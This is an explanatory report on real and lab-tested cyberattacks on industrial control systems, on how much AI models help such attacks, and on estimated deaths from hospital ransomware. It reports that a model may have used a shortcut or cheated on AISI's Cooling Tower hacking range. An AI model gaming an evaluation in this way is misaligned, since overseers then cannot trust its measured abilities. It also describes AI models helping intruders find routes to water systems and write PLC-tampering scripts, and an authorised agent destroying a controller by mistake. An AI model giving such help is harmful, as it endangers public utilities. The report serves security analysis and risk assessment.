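The malware caused the plant to shut down twice, in June and August, though an attacker who disables a safety system would want the plant to keep running. A Triconex controller runs the same program on three processors and compares the results. When a check failed, the controllers safely stopped the plant, as designed. Staff took the June shutdown for a mechanical or technical fault, so the hackers stayed in the network for two more months.

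Nobody was hurt. To cause an explosion, the hackers would also have had to push the plant into a dangerous state. Investigators found that the hackers had reached the ordinary control network, but nobody has shown that they had a plan to put the plant in danger. They may have been preparing to use the access later. The United States has charged an employee of a Russian government research institute with the attack.

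The hackers benefited from a mistake by the plant's owner. Staff had left the physical key on the Triconex controllers in the position that allows reprogramming over the network. Turning it to block changes might have stopped an attack that took years to prepare.

### The Iranian steel mill

On June 27, 2022, a group calling itself Gonjeshke Darande, or Predatory Sparrow, said it had attacked three Iranian steel companies. It published security-camera video that appears to show the inside of the Khuzestan Steel Company. In the video, workers leave the area, and a few minutes later a machine spills molten metal and starts a fire.

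There is little other evidence. The head of the company said that it had stopped the attack and that the production lines were undamaged, partly because a power cut had already halted work. The group had an obvious reason to exaggerate the damage, and the company had one to play it down. Security researchers later analysed malware linked to the attack, but that malware wiped office computers. Nobody has published which controller the hackers reached or what commands they sent to the machine.

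If the video is what it appears to be, this is one of very few cases in which hackers started a fire. Gonjeshke Darande presents itself as a group of activists, though many analysts suspect it has ties to Israel. The group said it had taken care to protect innocent people, and the workers had left before the metal spilled. An attacker with the same access and less concern for the workers could have killed some of them.

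### Years of preparation

| Attack | Known preparation | What the attackers had to understand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | At least four years | The plant's layout, its Siemens PLCs and how centrifuges fail | About 1,000 centrifuges removed, cause disputed |
| Ukraine, 2015 | At least six months inside the networks | Three companies' control programs | 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours |
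| Ukraine, 2016 | Months, by most accounts | Communication formats used in substations | A fifth of Kyiv's power lost for about an hour |
| Triton | About three years after the first break-in | A safety controller's private format and inner workings | Two safe shutdowns |
| Iranian steel mill | Not public | Not public | A fire, according to the attackers' video |

Four years passed between the earliest traces of Stuxnet's development, in November 2005, and the suspected damage. Its designers needed equipment as well as knowledge. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had developed it together and tested it on centrifuges of the same design as those it targeted. Neither government has acknowledged this. Investigators believe that Triton's programmers also had a safety controller to practise on, because the programmers had deciphered a communication format that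 the controller's maker kept private.

The hackers spent much of this time staying hidden and learning how each site worked. Somebody who already knows the site can skip that. Vitek Boden knew the sewage controls in Maroochy Shire, Australia, because he had worked for the company that installed them. In 2000, without a team of specialists, he used a laptop and a radio to take over pumping stations there and released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks and waterways.

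### The refrigeration attacks

The attacks on European shops in late 2026 took much less skill. One night in October, hackers changed the settings on refrigeration controllers in French supermarkets, and frozen food thawed. The finance minister said about 700 of 10,000 supermarkets were affected (James, 2026, *Cyberattacks sabotage French blood banks after supermarkets hit*). Shops in Belgium and the Netherlands had the same problem.

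A second wave began around midnight on November 1. Zorz (2026), in *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets*, reports that the hackers put Belgian units into defrost mode, which normally warms the cooling coils briefly to melt the ice. In Sweden they set freezers to 50°C, and in Athens the owner of a butcher's shop found a unit set to 150°C. A refrigerator can't get that hot, but because the food is already colder than the setting, the controller never starts the cooling.

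Shops have connected these controllers to the internet so that managers can watch the temperature in hundreds of stores and technicians can fix faults without a visit. Chan, Burrows and Hadjicostis (2026) report in *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* that French investigators blamed outdated remote-control modules made by Danfoss and Copeland. Danfoss said that most of the affected products no longer received security updates, and Copeland found a vulnerability in controllers it had stopped making. Many owners therefore had no fix to install, and a Belgian refrigeration company told reporters that a thorough repair meant physically modifying the units.

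The attacks spoiled tons of food worth millions of euros. Spoiled food is damaged goods, so the attacks belong in grade 3 of the five grades of harm. That is a higher grade than the Ukrainian blackouts, though the attacks were no more important. *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* (Coker, 2026) listed nine countries in the second wave on November 3, and another count had reached 11 a day later. The NCSC confirmed on November 10 that hackers had also attacked cooling controls in Switzerland.

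The Irish chain SuperValu removed chilled and frozen food from 13 stores as a precaution. In Athens, staff noticed the problem when they started work at 4 a.m. A technician regained control of the unit in about two hours, and the meat did not spoil.

### Did the hackers reach blood banks?

Hackers tampered with cold stores used by the French national blood service, but no blood was lost. The stores held frozen plasma for transfusions and samples used to monitor them. James cites a report by the French weekly *Le Canard Enchaîné* that the hackers changed the temperature settings from about −30°C to 110°C. In a statement quoted in *French blood service hit by Europe-wide cyberattacks on refrigeration* (Martin, 2026), the blood service has since confirmed that the hackers raised temperature and defrosting limits "to very high levels", but it did not give the 110°C figure. A spokesperson said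 the attack had affected three sites.

Alarms alerted the staff, who regained control of some cold rooms and moved the contents of others elsewhere. The service reported no harm to anyone's health and no loss of blood products. It said the hackers had reached its cold rooms through a supplier of refrigeration equipment and had not targeted it directly. The hackers may not have known that some of the controllers they were changing belonged to a blood service.

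This was still the most dangerous part of the refrigeration attacks, because the setting change that spoils a supermarket's ice cream can also spoil plasma that a patient needs. The blood service had alarms, staff on duty at night and spare cold rooms. A small clinic with one freezer and no weekend staff might have lost everything in the freezer.

### The attacks on American water systems

On July 26 and 27, 2026, hackers attacked more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, real counterparts of the invented water company. The worst-affected town that officials have named was Braham, which has about 1,700 residents. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) describes how an operator arrived on a Monday morning and found that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working.

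Braham still had water because its water tower can supply the town by gravity while the pump is stopped. WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* reports that the plant was down for nearly two hours. The city asked residents to use as little water as possible until treatment resumed. In Plymouth, a much larger city, hackers disrupted communications with two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, and staff ran the equipment by hand, according to The Hacker News (2026).

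The hackers' method was crude. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers*, a 2026 alert from the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency, explains that they connected to PLCs over the internet, then changed the devices' network addresses and passwords, so operators could no longer see or control the equipment. The alert describes hackers "turning on" passwords, which suggests that some of these PLCs had none, though many news reports blame default or weak passwords.

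The effects depended on what each PLC did. If an operator loses access to a PLC that only measures the level in a tank, the pumps keep running, but losing one that controls a pump can stop the water. Utilities told the FBI about flooding and loss of pressure. When pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep in through cracks in the pipes. CISA (2026) reported that some towns had to tell people to boil their water. The two July 30 alerts don't mention anyone falling ill.

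A police memo cited in SecureWorld's *Coordinated Cyberattack Taps into Minnesota's Water Systems* says the hackers were trying to contaminate drinking water by lowering the pressure. If so, they chose an unreliable method, because locking people out of a PLC doesn't necessarily make the pressure fall. US intelligence agencies think Iran was probably responsible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026).

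The number of victims grew over the following weeks. In late August, CISA confirmed that hackers had targeted more than 100 water systems in July alone (SecureWorld, *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*, 2026). Most had a PLC connected directly to a cellular modem. A contractor may have fitted the modem years earlier without telling anyone, so a utility could search its network for exposed equipment and miss it.

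The FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), updated a few days before the Minnesota attacks, describes a related campaign that went further than locking people out. The hackers copied the programs running on PLCs and studied or changed them. At one site they overrode the instructions that kept the equipment within safe limits but left the part of the program that ran it unchanged. They also disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so a machine could enter a dangerous state without the operators knowing.

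That resembles what Triton's programmers were trying to do, but these hackers changed the ordinary controller, so a separate safety system, such as the second sensor in the invented company's tank, would still work. A site that relied on its PLC for both control and safety would have lost both. The agencies reported disruption and financial losses in a few cases, but no destroyed machines.

### Was AI involved?

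Nobody has published evidence that AI took part in the refrigeration attacks or the July water attacks. The FBI and EPA's alert doesn't mention AI.

Some of the confusion comes from another warning, issued on August 19. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that US agencies had found hackers using AI-written scripts against PLCs in Siemens' S7 series. The agencies described this as reconnaissance and preparation for later attacks, and they did not name a culprit. By July 30 the FBI had seen the lockouts only on PLCs made by Rockwell Automation, although Sabin wrote that the Siemens device had played a key role in the water attacks. The same hackers may be behind both the lockouts and the Siemens activity, since the Iranian-linked group has also targeted Siemens PLCs, but that wouldn't show that they used AI in July.

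The main suggestion that hackers used AI against the refrigerators comes from an executive at the security company Claroty, whom Coker quotes as saying that AI helps attackers scan networks quickly. He was talking about attackers in general. The NCSC made announcements about refrigeration and about AI agents two weeks apart and did not connect them. Hundreds of shops lost their cooling on the same night, which suggests automation but not necessarily AI, because an ordinary script can change the same setting on hundreds of devices.

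This evidence can't rule out AI involvement. Investigators haven't identified the people who attacked the refrigerators, and Belgium's cybersecurity agency said they might never do so. If a model had helped write the script, a refrigeration controller would probably hold no trace of it. Either way, the attacks show that a hacker can do physical harm without AI and with very little knowledge of the machines.

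### A poisoning that may never have happened

In February 2021, the sheriff responsible for Oldsmar, a Florida city of about 15,000 people, announced that a hacker had tried to poison its water. The sheriff said an operator had watched someone take control of his screen and raise the setting for sodium hydroxide from 100 parts per million to 11,100. Water companies add small amounts of this chemical to make water less acidic, but at high concentrations it burns skin. The operator immediately changed the setting back.

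The Oldsmar incident, which was reported around the world as proof that hackers could poison a city, may not have involved a hacker. Two years later, the former city manager called it a "non-event" and said the employee who reported the attack had probably changed the setting by accident. The FBI said it could not confirm that a hacker was involved.

Even in the original version of the story, the water would have taken more than a day to reach anyone's tap, and the plant had other checks that should have caught the change. Oldsmar is therefore poor evidence that hackers can poison a city. It supports the complaint by James Lewis and other sceptics that people keep repeating plausible stories after the evidence no longer supports them. But the plant's remote access was badly protected, so an actual hacker could probably have changed the setting.

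The reported four-day shutdown of a British power plant in 2026 also calls for caution. Sabin points out that the public doesn't know what type of plant it was or which devices the hackers reached. A plant's owners may also shut it down as a precaution while they investigate.

### Crude harm and precise destruction

Attackers can easily do crude damage when a controller can be reached from the internet. The people who attacked the refrigerators didn't need to know the layout of any shop, because turning up the temperature has the same effect in all of them. A method that works on one device also works on every copy of it. The FBI and EPA warn that contractors often set up many customers' networks in much the same way, which lets an attacker who breaks into one use the same method on others.

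The machine's own functions limit this kind of harm. A hijacked refrigerator, for example, can spoil food but can't move around and attack people. To cause serious destruction, hackers usually have to push a machine past its physical limits without its operators or safety devices stopping them. Stuxnet's designers did this after years of work. Triton's programmers spent about three years on their attack, but it triggered the safe shutdown they presumably wanted to prevent.

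Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, thinks this difficulty is overrated. He told Greig that the reconnaissance US agencies had found was the first half of an attack, and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". Assante and Lee, by contrast, expect the second stage to take much more work at each site. Proctor is right about attacks like those on the refrigerators, where the second half is changing a setting, but the history of Triton suggests he is wrong about plants with a working, separate safety system.

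There are too few known cases to show how hard precise destruction is. Governments may have carried out successful sabotage that everyone mistook for an accident, which is how Stuxnet was meant to work. Few groups have tried, and some that could do more damage have chosen not to. Nobody knows whether the steel mill attack took weeks or years, so it doesn't support the assumption that every destructive attack requires as much effort as Stuxnet.

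How much AI would help attackers like these depends on how much of what they needed was knowledge. The attacks on Ukraine mostly required skilled people with time to learn unfamiliar control programs, and an AI system might replace some of that labour. It could also help decipher a private communication format, as Triton's programmers had to do. But attackers who need a hall of test centrifuges, or someone to carry a USB stick into a plant with no internet connection, can't get those from a model's advice. The people who thawed Europe's freezers needed none of this, so AI could have saved them only a little time.

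## Can AI systems attack industrial equipment?

In laboratory tests, AI agents have reached industrial controls and moved real machinery. There is much less evidence that they could wreck a plant whose safety system works.

Sceptics argue that industrial systems are separate, obscure and hard to manipulate, so an attacker faces three obstacles. The group attacking the water company would have to reach the network that the pump's PLC is on, then understand the PLC well enough to send a command that works. To do serious damage, it would also have to know which commands would burst a pipe before the second sensor cut the power. AI has made industrial equipment easier to reach and much easier to understand. Working out how to do damage is still a serious obstacle at plants with good safety systems, but barely an obstacle with something as simple as a freezer.

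### Cooling Tower

AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It includes ordinary IT as well as operational technology (OT), so a model can fail on the IT without ever attempting to attack the controls. As in The Last Ones, the model starts with access to the network, which nobody is defending.

No model had finished Cooling Tower by April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview tried and failed. AISI noted that the model got stuck on the IT sections, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

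A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. AISI's announcement gives the score but doesn't explain how the model succeeded. A model that worked out how the simulated plant runs would be more dangerous to other plants than one that found a shortcut in the simulation. AISI later found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so the model may have used a shortcut here.

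The IT sections of Cooling Tower stopped Mythos Preview in April, but newer models are much better at this kind of work. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy, which AISI calls its hardest range to date, so those sections would probably not delay it for long. But Zero Energy is an office network, so that result doesn't show how well the model could attack industrial equipment such as a pump.

### Reaching the control network

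The Booz Allen test is better evidence about real machinery. Townsend reports that the AI models started from a compromised device at the edge of the network and reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They found other ways forward when blocked and moved physical equipment within minutes. Booz Allen ran the test in its own isolated laboratory, so 16 minutes may be a poor estimate for a plant with a different layout or with staff watching the network.

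Attackers often don't need to go through an office network to reach industrial equipment. According to Help Net Security, the security company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices between September and November 2025, sent to 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries. Only one machine tried to change the data. Forescout has found tens of thousands of exposed converters, which connect older equipment to modern networks, and 22 new vulnerabilities in two makers' products. Attackers can also reach devices exposed to the internet without using AI.

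The sceptics are right that AI can't reach a site's pumps through the billing office or the internet if nothing connects them. But owners can be wrong about which sites are isolated, as the American water attacks showed. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warns that owners can make the same mistake about PLCs that outside contractors can reach remotely.

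### Understanding unfamiliar devices

Experts interviewed in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) agree with Hultquist that AI is removing the protection of obscurity. But they think AI is also helping defenders, who have found the same equipment difficult to secure.

AI systems have some of the skills needed to attack industrial equipment. In *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report that their own system finished in the top ten of a 48-hour industrial hacking contest with more than 1,000 teams. They were interested in skills such as malware analysis and reverse engineering, which defenders need as much as attackers do. However, contest puzzles have known answers, and no real service, such as a water supply, depends on them.

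Forescout's test shows how hard some devices can be to attack. Claude adapted an exploit for a real PLC with a researcher's guidance. It started with a working exploit for a similar PLC, the target's built-in software and access to the device, but it still pursued false leads and needed help reading the software. The final stage took eight and a half hours and cost $535.74 in AI use. Once Claude understood why its earlier attempts had failed, it produced two working versions in 12 minutes.

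Forescout accepts that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI, so Claude may have been no help to an expert on this device. But the successful attempt used Claude Opus 4.6, which was far worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits in Anthropic's tests. Attackers also rarely need an exploit this difficult. Forescout points out that several well-known industrial attacks controlled PLCs through the ordinary communication protocols that engineers use, and writing a script for one of those is much easier for a language model.

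### The Frenos study

In a study published in October 2026, the security company Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten AI models, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026). In 2,520 of the tests, the model received information about a possible target and had to plan a complete industrial attack to achieve a particular objective.

| Models | Successful attack plans |
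|---|---|
| The three best models | About 90% |
| The strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| The strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos scored the plans but did not carry out the attacks. A plan for reaching the town's pump could be sensible and still fail because someone has changed a password. The models also received information that a real attacker would have to gather, so the study left out some of the hardest work.

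Frenos sells security products, so it benefits if industrial companies are worried. Its figures may still be right, but it has not named the models, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. They also can't tell whether the low-scoring frontier models lacked the ability or refused to help, or whether the three best models are open to the public.

The scores could also be too low. Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that the software guiding the models was fairly simple and that better software could have improved their results. An attacker can also ask for more than one plan. If each plan had an independent 36.2% chance of being sound, at least one of three plans would be sound about 74% of the time. But an attacker who knows little about industrial systems may not be able to tell which.

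### Attempts on real control systems

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* examines the intrusion at the water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area, where AI helped the attacker, who wasn't looking for industrial equipment.

The attacker told Claude to gather information from the utility's office network. Claude found a server that passed data between that network and the industrial systems and, without any hint, recognised that the server could be a way to reach the water equipment. It then studied the maker's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None of them worked, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker got into the industrial systems.

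Help Net Security considers Claude's ability to identify the server more important than the failed attack. A thief who might otherwise have left with only customer records learned of a possible route to a city's water system. This reduces the knowledge an attacker needs, although damaging the equipment behind the server takes much more knowledge than recognising that the server is important. Dragos concluded that current models make industrial systems more visible to intruders but don't give them new ways to attack those systems. The models in this case were older than Mythos Preview.

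The August 2026 warning about Siemens PLCs is evidence of more direct preparation. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA describe AI-generated scripts that are disguised as ordinary monitoring tools and can read and change a PLC's memory and program. The attackers combined public information about the PLCs with freely available software, and they looked for devices with old flaws or default passwords. Some press reports, including TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*, described AI-generated malware hitting American infrastructure.

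The agencies list injuries and damaged machines among the possible consequences, but they report no case in which these scripts caused either. Even so, they believe AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write working tools. The PLC models under threat include some that Siemens makes for safety systems, which is worrying, although the agencies don't report that anyone has defeated one.

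At least one experienced hacking group now routinely uses AI. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) describes research by the security company Recorded Future on an Iranian group that attacks PLCs. The group used to rely on personal chatbot accounts, some of which OpenAI banned in 2024, and now runs AI tools on its own infrastructure. It was still targeting PLCs at the end of October.

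Recorded Future thinks the group probably belongs to Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. On November 9, France blamed that unit for the October attack on French supermarkets. But the researchers have not connected the group's servers to the supermarket attack, and the group's use of AI elsewhere doesn't show that AI helped to thaw the food.

### Knowing what would do damage

Attackers who reach industrial equipment often don't know what to do with it. The security company Kaspersky reviewed about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026 and described many attempts to interfere with the equipment as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Help Net Security contrasts two attacks from that review, both on Israeli targets. In one, an intruder at a food producer changed valve settings so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors of a refrigeration system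 and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. In the other, malware called ZionSiphon, designed to sabotage water treatment plants, deleted itself because of a programming error.

Help Net Security attributes the difference to knowledge of the machinery. That explanation is convincing for the food producer, where the intruder seems to have understood what would destroy a compressor, but less so for ZionSiphon. Its developers meant to cause harm by raising chlorine, flow and pressure, and they failed because they made a coding mistake and left other parts unfinished. AI is good at fixing those problems, so the next malware of this kind might work well enough to test a plant's safeguards.

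A language model can also supply general engineering knowledge. Textbooks explain how refrigeration works and why liquid ruins a compressor, but not how one town's engineers connected their tank. A model might correctly conclude that the water company's tank will overfill if the pump keeps running, without accounting for the overflow pipe. If the attacker steals the site's drawings, the model can read them far faster than a person. If the drawings are out of date, it may produce a plan that sounds convincing but has no effect.

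Studying the plant for longer might reveal such details. Thomas says AI "doesn't have the problem with patience", and another expert interviewed by Sabin thinks agents can already explore and analyse industrial systems without necessarily setting off alarms. This weakens the argument that such attacks take too much human labour, but the risk of discovery still grows the longer an intruder stays.

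An agent that moves equipment in a laboratory has not shown that it can break that equipment when a separate safety system protects it. Triton's programmers had years to prepare but caused only two safe shutdowns. Experts at Forescout have shown how an attacker could override the safety system of a movable bridge, but doing so took substantial skill and effort, and they advised most organisations to worry about other things first. They now think AI could make such attacks more practical.

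A useful test would give an agent control of a realistic plant with an independent safety system, along with the documents an intruder could steal, and check whether it could cause damage that engineers had not already ruled out. Until someone publishes such a result, the sceptics' best argument about industrial sabotage is that it requires detailed knowledge of the plant. That argument doesn't apply to equipment that an ordinary setting can ruin. In the October attack on French shops, the hackers changed only the defrost settings, but IntelFusions reports that the attack caused fires and damaged equipment as well as spoiling food.

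### Damage by mistake

An attacker who doesn't understand a plant can still disrupt it, even with a failed attack. In Forescout's test, Claude destroyed the PLC by overwriting memory the device needed while trying to extend the working exploit into a remote-control tool. Forescout considers this kind of mistake by an authorised agent a more immediate risk than an agent deciding by itself to attack a controller.

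Better hacking skill may not bring better judgment. The security company XBOW tested Mythos Preview and rated it good or excellent at detecting vulnerabilities but only mediocre on command safety, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. XBOW summed up the weakness as "Technically right, practically wrong". A bad command in an office may crash a server that a technician can restart, but at a plant it may stop a pump or destroy a controller for which the owner has no spare.

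A spy who wants to stay hidden has reason to avoid such mistakes, but a vandal or extortionist may not care. The likely result is still a stoppage or a ruined device. If a clumsy agent disabled the water company's PLC, the pump might stop, and the town would have until the tank ran dry to get the pump running by hand.

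## How often do cyberattacks injure or kill people?

Cyberattacks have probably killed dozens of hospital patients, although official records show hardly any of these deaths. No known cyberattack has caused mass casualties.

The sceptics' claim that cyberattacks hardly ever kill anyone therefore has some support. Ciaran Martin notes that most official statistics attribute no deaths to cyberattacks, though he makes an exception for healthcare. The attacks on centrifuges, power grids, pumps and refrigerators caused no confirmed deaths either. If hackers had blown up a chemical plant and killed 50 workers, the deaths would have been obvious, even if the cause took longer to find, but deaths from interrupted medical care are much harder to detect.

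### How a death goes uncounted

Suppose ransomware shuts down a hospital's computers on the night a man has a heart attack. The ambulance takes him to a hospital further away, and he dies soon after arriving. His death certificate correctly gives a heart attack as the cause, so his death is counted under heart disease. Examining his body can't show whether he would have survived at the nearer hospital.

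Short delays in emergency care seem to affect survival. Krebs on Security (2019) describes a study of American marathons, which take ambulances away from their normal work. The study looked at people who went to nearby hospitals with a heart attack or cardiac arrest. On marathon days, their morning ambulance journeys took 4.4 minutes longer than on other days, and more of them died within 30 days. Cyberattacks can cause longer detours. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026) reports that the University of New Mexico's health system sent ambulances to other hospitals in October 2026 and cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics.

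An attack can also stop staff from recording the harm it does. In *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries. They note that hospitals usually record medical mistakes and near misses on the computers that an attack disables. They also searched the discussion site Reddit, where some staff wrote that they had kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs. Others described patients dying while broken phones, pagers or electronic doors kept help from reaching them. Because these posts are anonymous, they can help show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

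Researchers can show that a cyberattack killed people, even when they can't identify which people, by comparing the number of deaths with the number they would normally expect. They use the same method for heatwaves.

### American Medicare patients

The best estimate comes from records of Medicare, the US government health insurance program that mainly covers people aged 65 or over. *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked these records to a list of ransomware attacks on hospitals between 2016 and 2021. An earlier version (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) counted 74 attacks affecting 163 hospitals.

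The researchers focused on patients already in hospital when the attack came to light. A hospital under attack turns ambulances away, so its new patients may be healthier or sicker than usual, but the attack can't have affected who was admitted before it.

Even so, people in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than people who have recently gone home, because sicker patients stay longer. The researchers therefore measured the difference between the two groups' death rates at the attacked hospitals. They measured the same difference at similar, unaffected hospitals in the same state but a different hospital region. If the difference was larger at the attacked hospitals, the attack was the likely reason. As a check, they repeated the comparison with hospitals that ransomware hit at least five weeks later.

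| Comparison hospitals | Average death rate | Estimated increase | Range allowing for chance (95%) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar hospitals in the same state | 3.74% | 1.27 percentage points | 0.4 to 2.1 points | 34% |
| Hospitals attacked later | 3.64% | 1.40 percentage points | 0.5 to 2.3 points | 38% |

Straw and colleagues report a total of 69 to 76 deaths, or about one a month. That range is too narrow because it reflects only the choice of comparison hospitals. When chance is also considered, the true number could plausibly be from about 20 to 125. The total also leaves out anyone who died because an ambulance had to go elsewhere, and patients without this insurance, who include most younger adults and children.

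Two findings are good evidence that the attacks caused the extra deaths. In the appendix to the published paper, the estimate barely changes when Neprash and colleagues adjust for patients' age, illnesses and treatment. The earlier version found a larger increase, of 1.28 to 1.87 points, for the 31 attacks that visibly delayed care or diverted ambulances.

But the result is less certain than the headline figure of 34–38% suggests. The earlier version found smaller increases of 0.77 and 1.2 points, and the first fell just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. That version estimated a total of 42 to 67 deaths, as SecureWorld (2024) reported. Leaving out the two largest attacks lowers the published estimates only slightly, but chance can no longer be clearly ruled out for one of them.

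McGlave and colleagues also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. The attacks may have hastened some deaths that would have come within weeks anyway. Hospitals without working computers may also have been slower to move dying patients to a hospice, so that more of them died on the ward. The study is therefore better evidence of whether attacks increase deaths in hospital than of how much life the patients lost.

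Some published estimates are much higher. The blog post *when hospitals go dark* (2026) cites a researcher at Vanderbilt University who put deaths from healthcare data breaches at up to 2,100 a year in the United States. According to McGlave and colleagues, research on data breaches relies largely on public records that include misplaced laptops and staff reading files without permission as well as hacking. The 2,100 estimate is therefore a poor guide to how many people hackers have killed.

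### What a single hospital would see

The attacked hospitals admitted an average of 3,334 Medicare patients a year, or about 64 a week. Suppose ransomware hits a hospital with 64 such patients on its wards:

1. At a death rate of 3.74%, the hospital would normally expect 64 × 0.0374 = 2.4 of them to die.
2. A 34% increase adds 2.4 × 0.34 = 0.8 deaths.
3. The hospital should now expect 3.2 deaths.

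Four of the hospital's 64 patients might die. Nobody would have reason to be suspicious, because four or more would die about 22% of the time without any attack. Doctors could review all four cases without being able to tell which patient would have lived without the attack, because all four were seriously ill.

Researchers can see the pattern only when they combine data from many hospitals. Among 6,400 patients at 100 such hospitals, about 239 would normally die, and the attacks would cause about 81 more deaths. Chance alone would typically change the total by only about 15. Yet each hospital could truthfully report that it had no evidence that the attack killed anyone. The actual study has a wider margin of error because real hospitals differ in ways this example ignores.

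### Neighbouring hospitals

McGlave and colleagues report that the number of patients at a hospital falls by 17–25% in the first week of a cyberattack and takes two to three weeks to recover. Most of the patients the hospital loses go to others nearby. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (2024) cites an attack on four facilities that increased emergency visits at nearby hospitals by 15%.

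The most alarming result comes from a study, cited by Straw and colleagues, of hospitals near a ransomware victim. During the attack, the share of patients with cardiac arrest outside hospital who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. Cardiac arrest can cause brain damage within minutes, so a crowded emergency department could plausibly make a large difference. But 4.5% could mean one patient in 22, and in a group that small, a few cases can change the rate a lot by chance.

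Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths among patients who were already in neighbouring hospitals. The estimated increase for hospitals in the same region was 0.13 percentage points, with a margin of error that easily includes zero. The earlier version found no rise among the neighbours' new patients either. These results don't necessarily conflict with the cardiac arrest study. Cardiac arrest patients are a small share of all admissions, so many more of them could die without much effect on a hospital's overall death rate. Those who die in the emergency department may also never become inpatients.

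Good Morning America reports that Josh Corman, a specialist in healthcare security, and his colleagues studied Vermont during a ransomware attack and found that hospitals reached a level of stress linked to more patient deaths. This evidence is indirect because they looked at strain on hospitals instead of counting deaths. Inferring deaths from it requires assuming that strain from a cyberattack is as deadly as strain from other causes.

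Rural patients have fewer alternatives. Another study in the review found that the nearest hospital still working normally was four to seven times further away, in distance and travel time, from attacked rural hospitals than from attacked urban ones.

### WannaCry in English hospitals

The sceptics' main evidence comes from WannaCry, malware that reached England's National Health Service on May 12, 2017. It infected 34 hospital trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals, and locked staff out of computers and devices such as MRI scanners. Five trusts diverted ambulances. A security researcher found a way to stop the malware from spreading that evening, but the disruption lasted about a week.

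*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared infected trusts with uninfected ones between April and June. The infected trusts admitted about 6% fewer patients during the week of the attack and cancelled about 13,500 outpatient appointments. It found no difference in deaths.

This is evidence against the idea that every large attack on hospitals kills many people, but it can't show that WannaCry killed nobody. The study counted only deaths in accident and emergency departments, so it missed deaths on the wards, where the American study found extra deaths. Its margin of error was about 0.1 deaths per trust per day, and the average was only 0.3, so it could have missed an increase of a third, about as large as the one in the American study. Across the infected trusts with emergency departments, an increase that size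 would mean very roughly 20 extra deaths over the week.

The attack could also have killed people later. The NHS identified at least 139 cancelled appointments for patients with possible cancer. If a delay allowed a tumour to spread, the patient might have died years after the study's data ended.

A later study, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, gives weak evidence to the contrary. It found that hospitals affected by WannaCry scored about seven points worse on a standardised index of deaths in 2017. The study was about sharing medical records and wasn't designed to test the effect of the attack. One week of disruption seems unlikely to change a whole year's figures that much. A better explanation may be that hospitals with outdated computers also had other problems.

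Yearly figures can also hide a brief rise in deaths. Straw and colleagues describe a study that compared years with and without a ransomware attack and found no difference in deaths. If an attack raised deaths by 34% for one week and had no effect in the other 51, the yearly total would rise by less than 1%.

### Deaths that investigators examined

Looking at individual patients avoids these statistical problems, but it requires investigators to decide what would have happened without the attack.

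In 2020, ransomware hit the university hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, and an ambulance carrying a seriously ill woman had to go to another hospital. She died, and prosecutors opened a negligent homicide investigation against the unknown attackers. The attack delayed her treatment, but investigators did not establish that the delay killed her, and a homicide case requires that proof. People still often cite her death as the first from ransomware.

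An American family made a similar claim about a baby born in July 2019 at Springhill Memorial Hospital in Alabama. SecureWorld reports that ransomware had disabled the screens on which staff watched babies' heartbeats. According to the lawsuit, staff did not notice that the umbilical cord was around the baby's neck. The baby suffered a severe brain injury and died nine months later. The doctor wrote to a nurse manager that she would have delivered the baby by caesarean section if she had seen the readings, and that "This was preventable." The hospital denied responsibility and settled the case, so no court decided whether the attack had caused the death.

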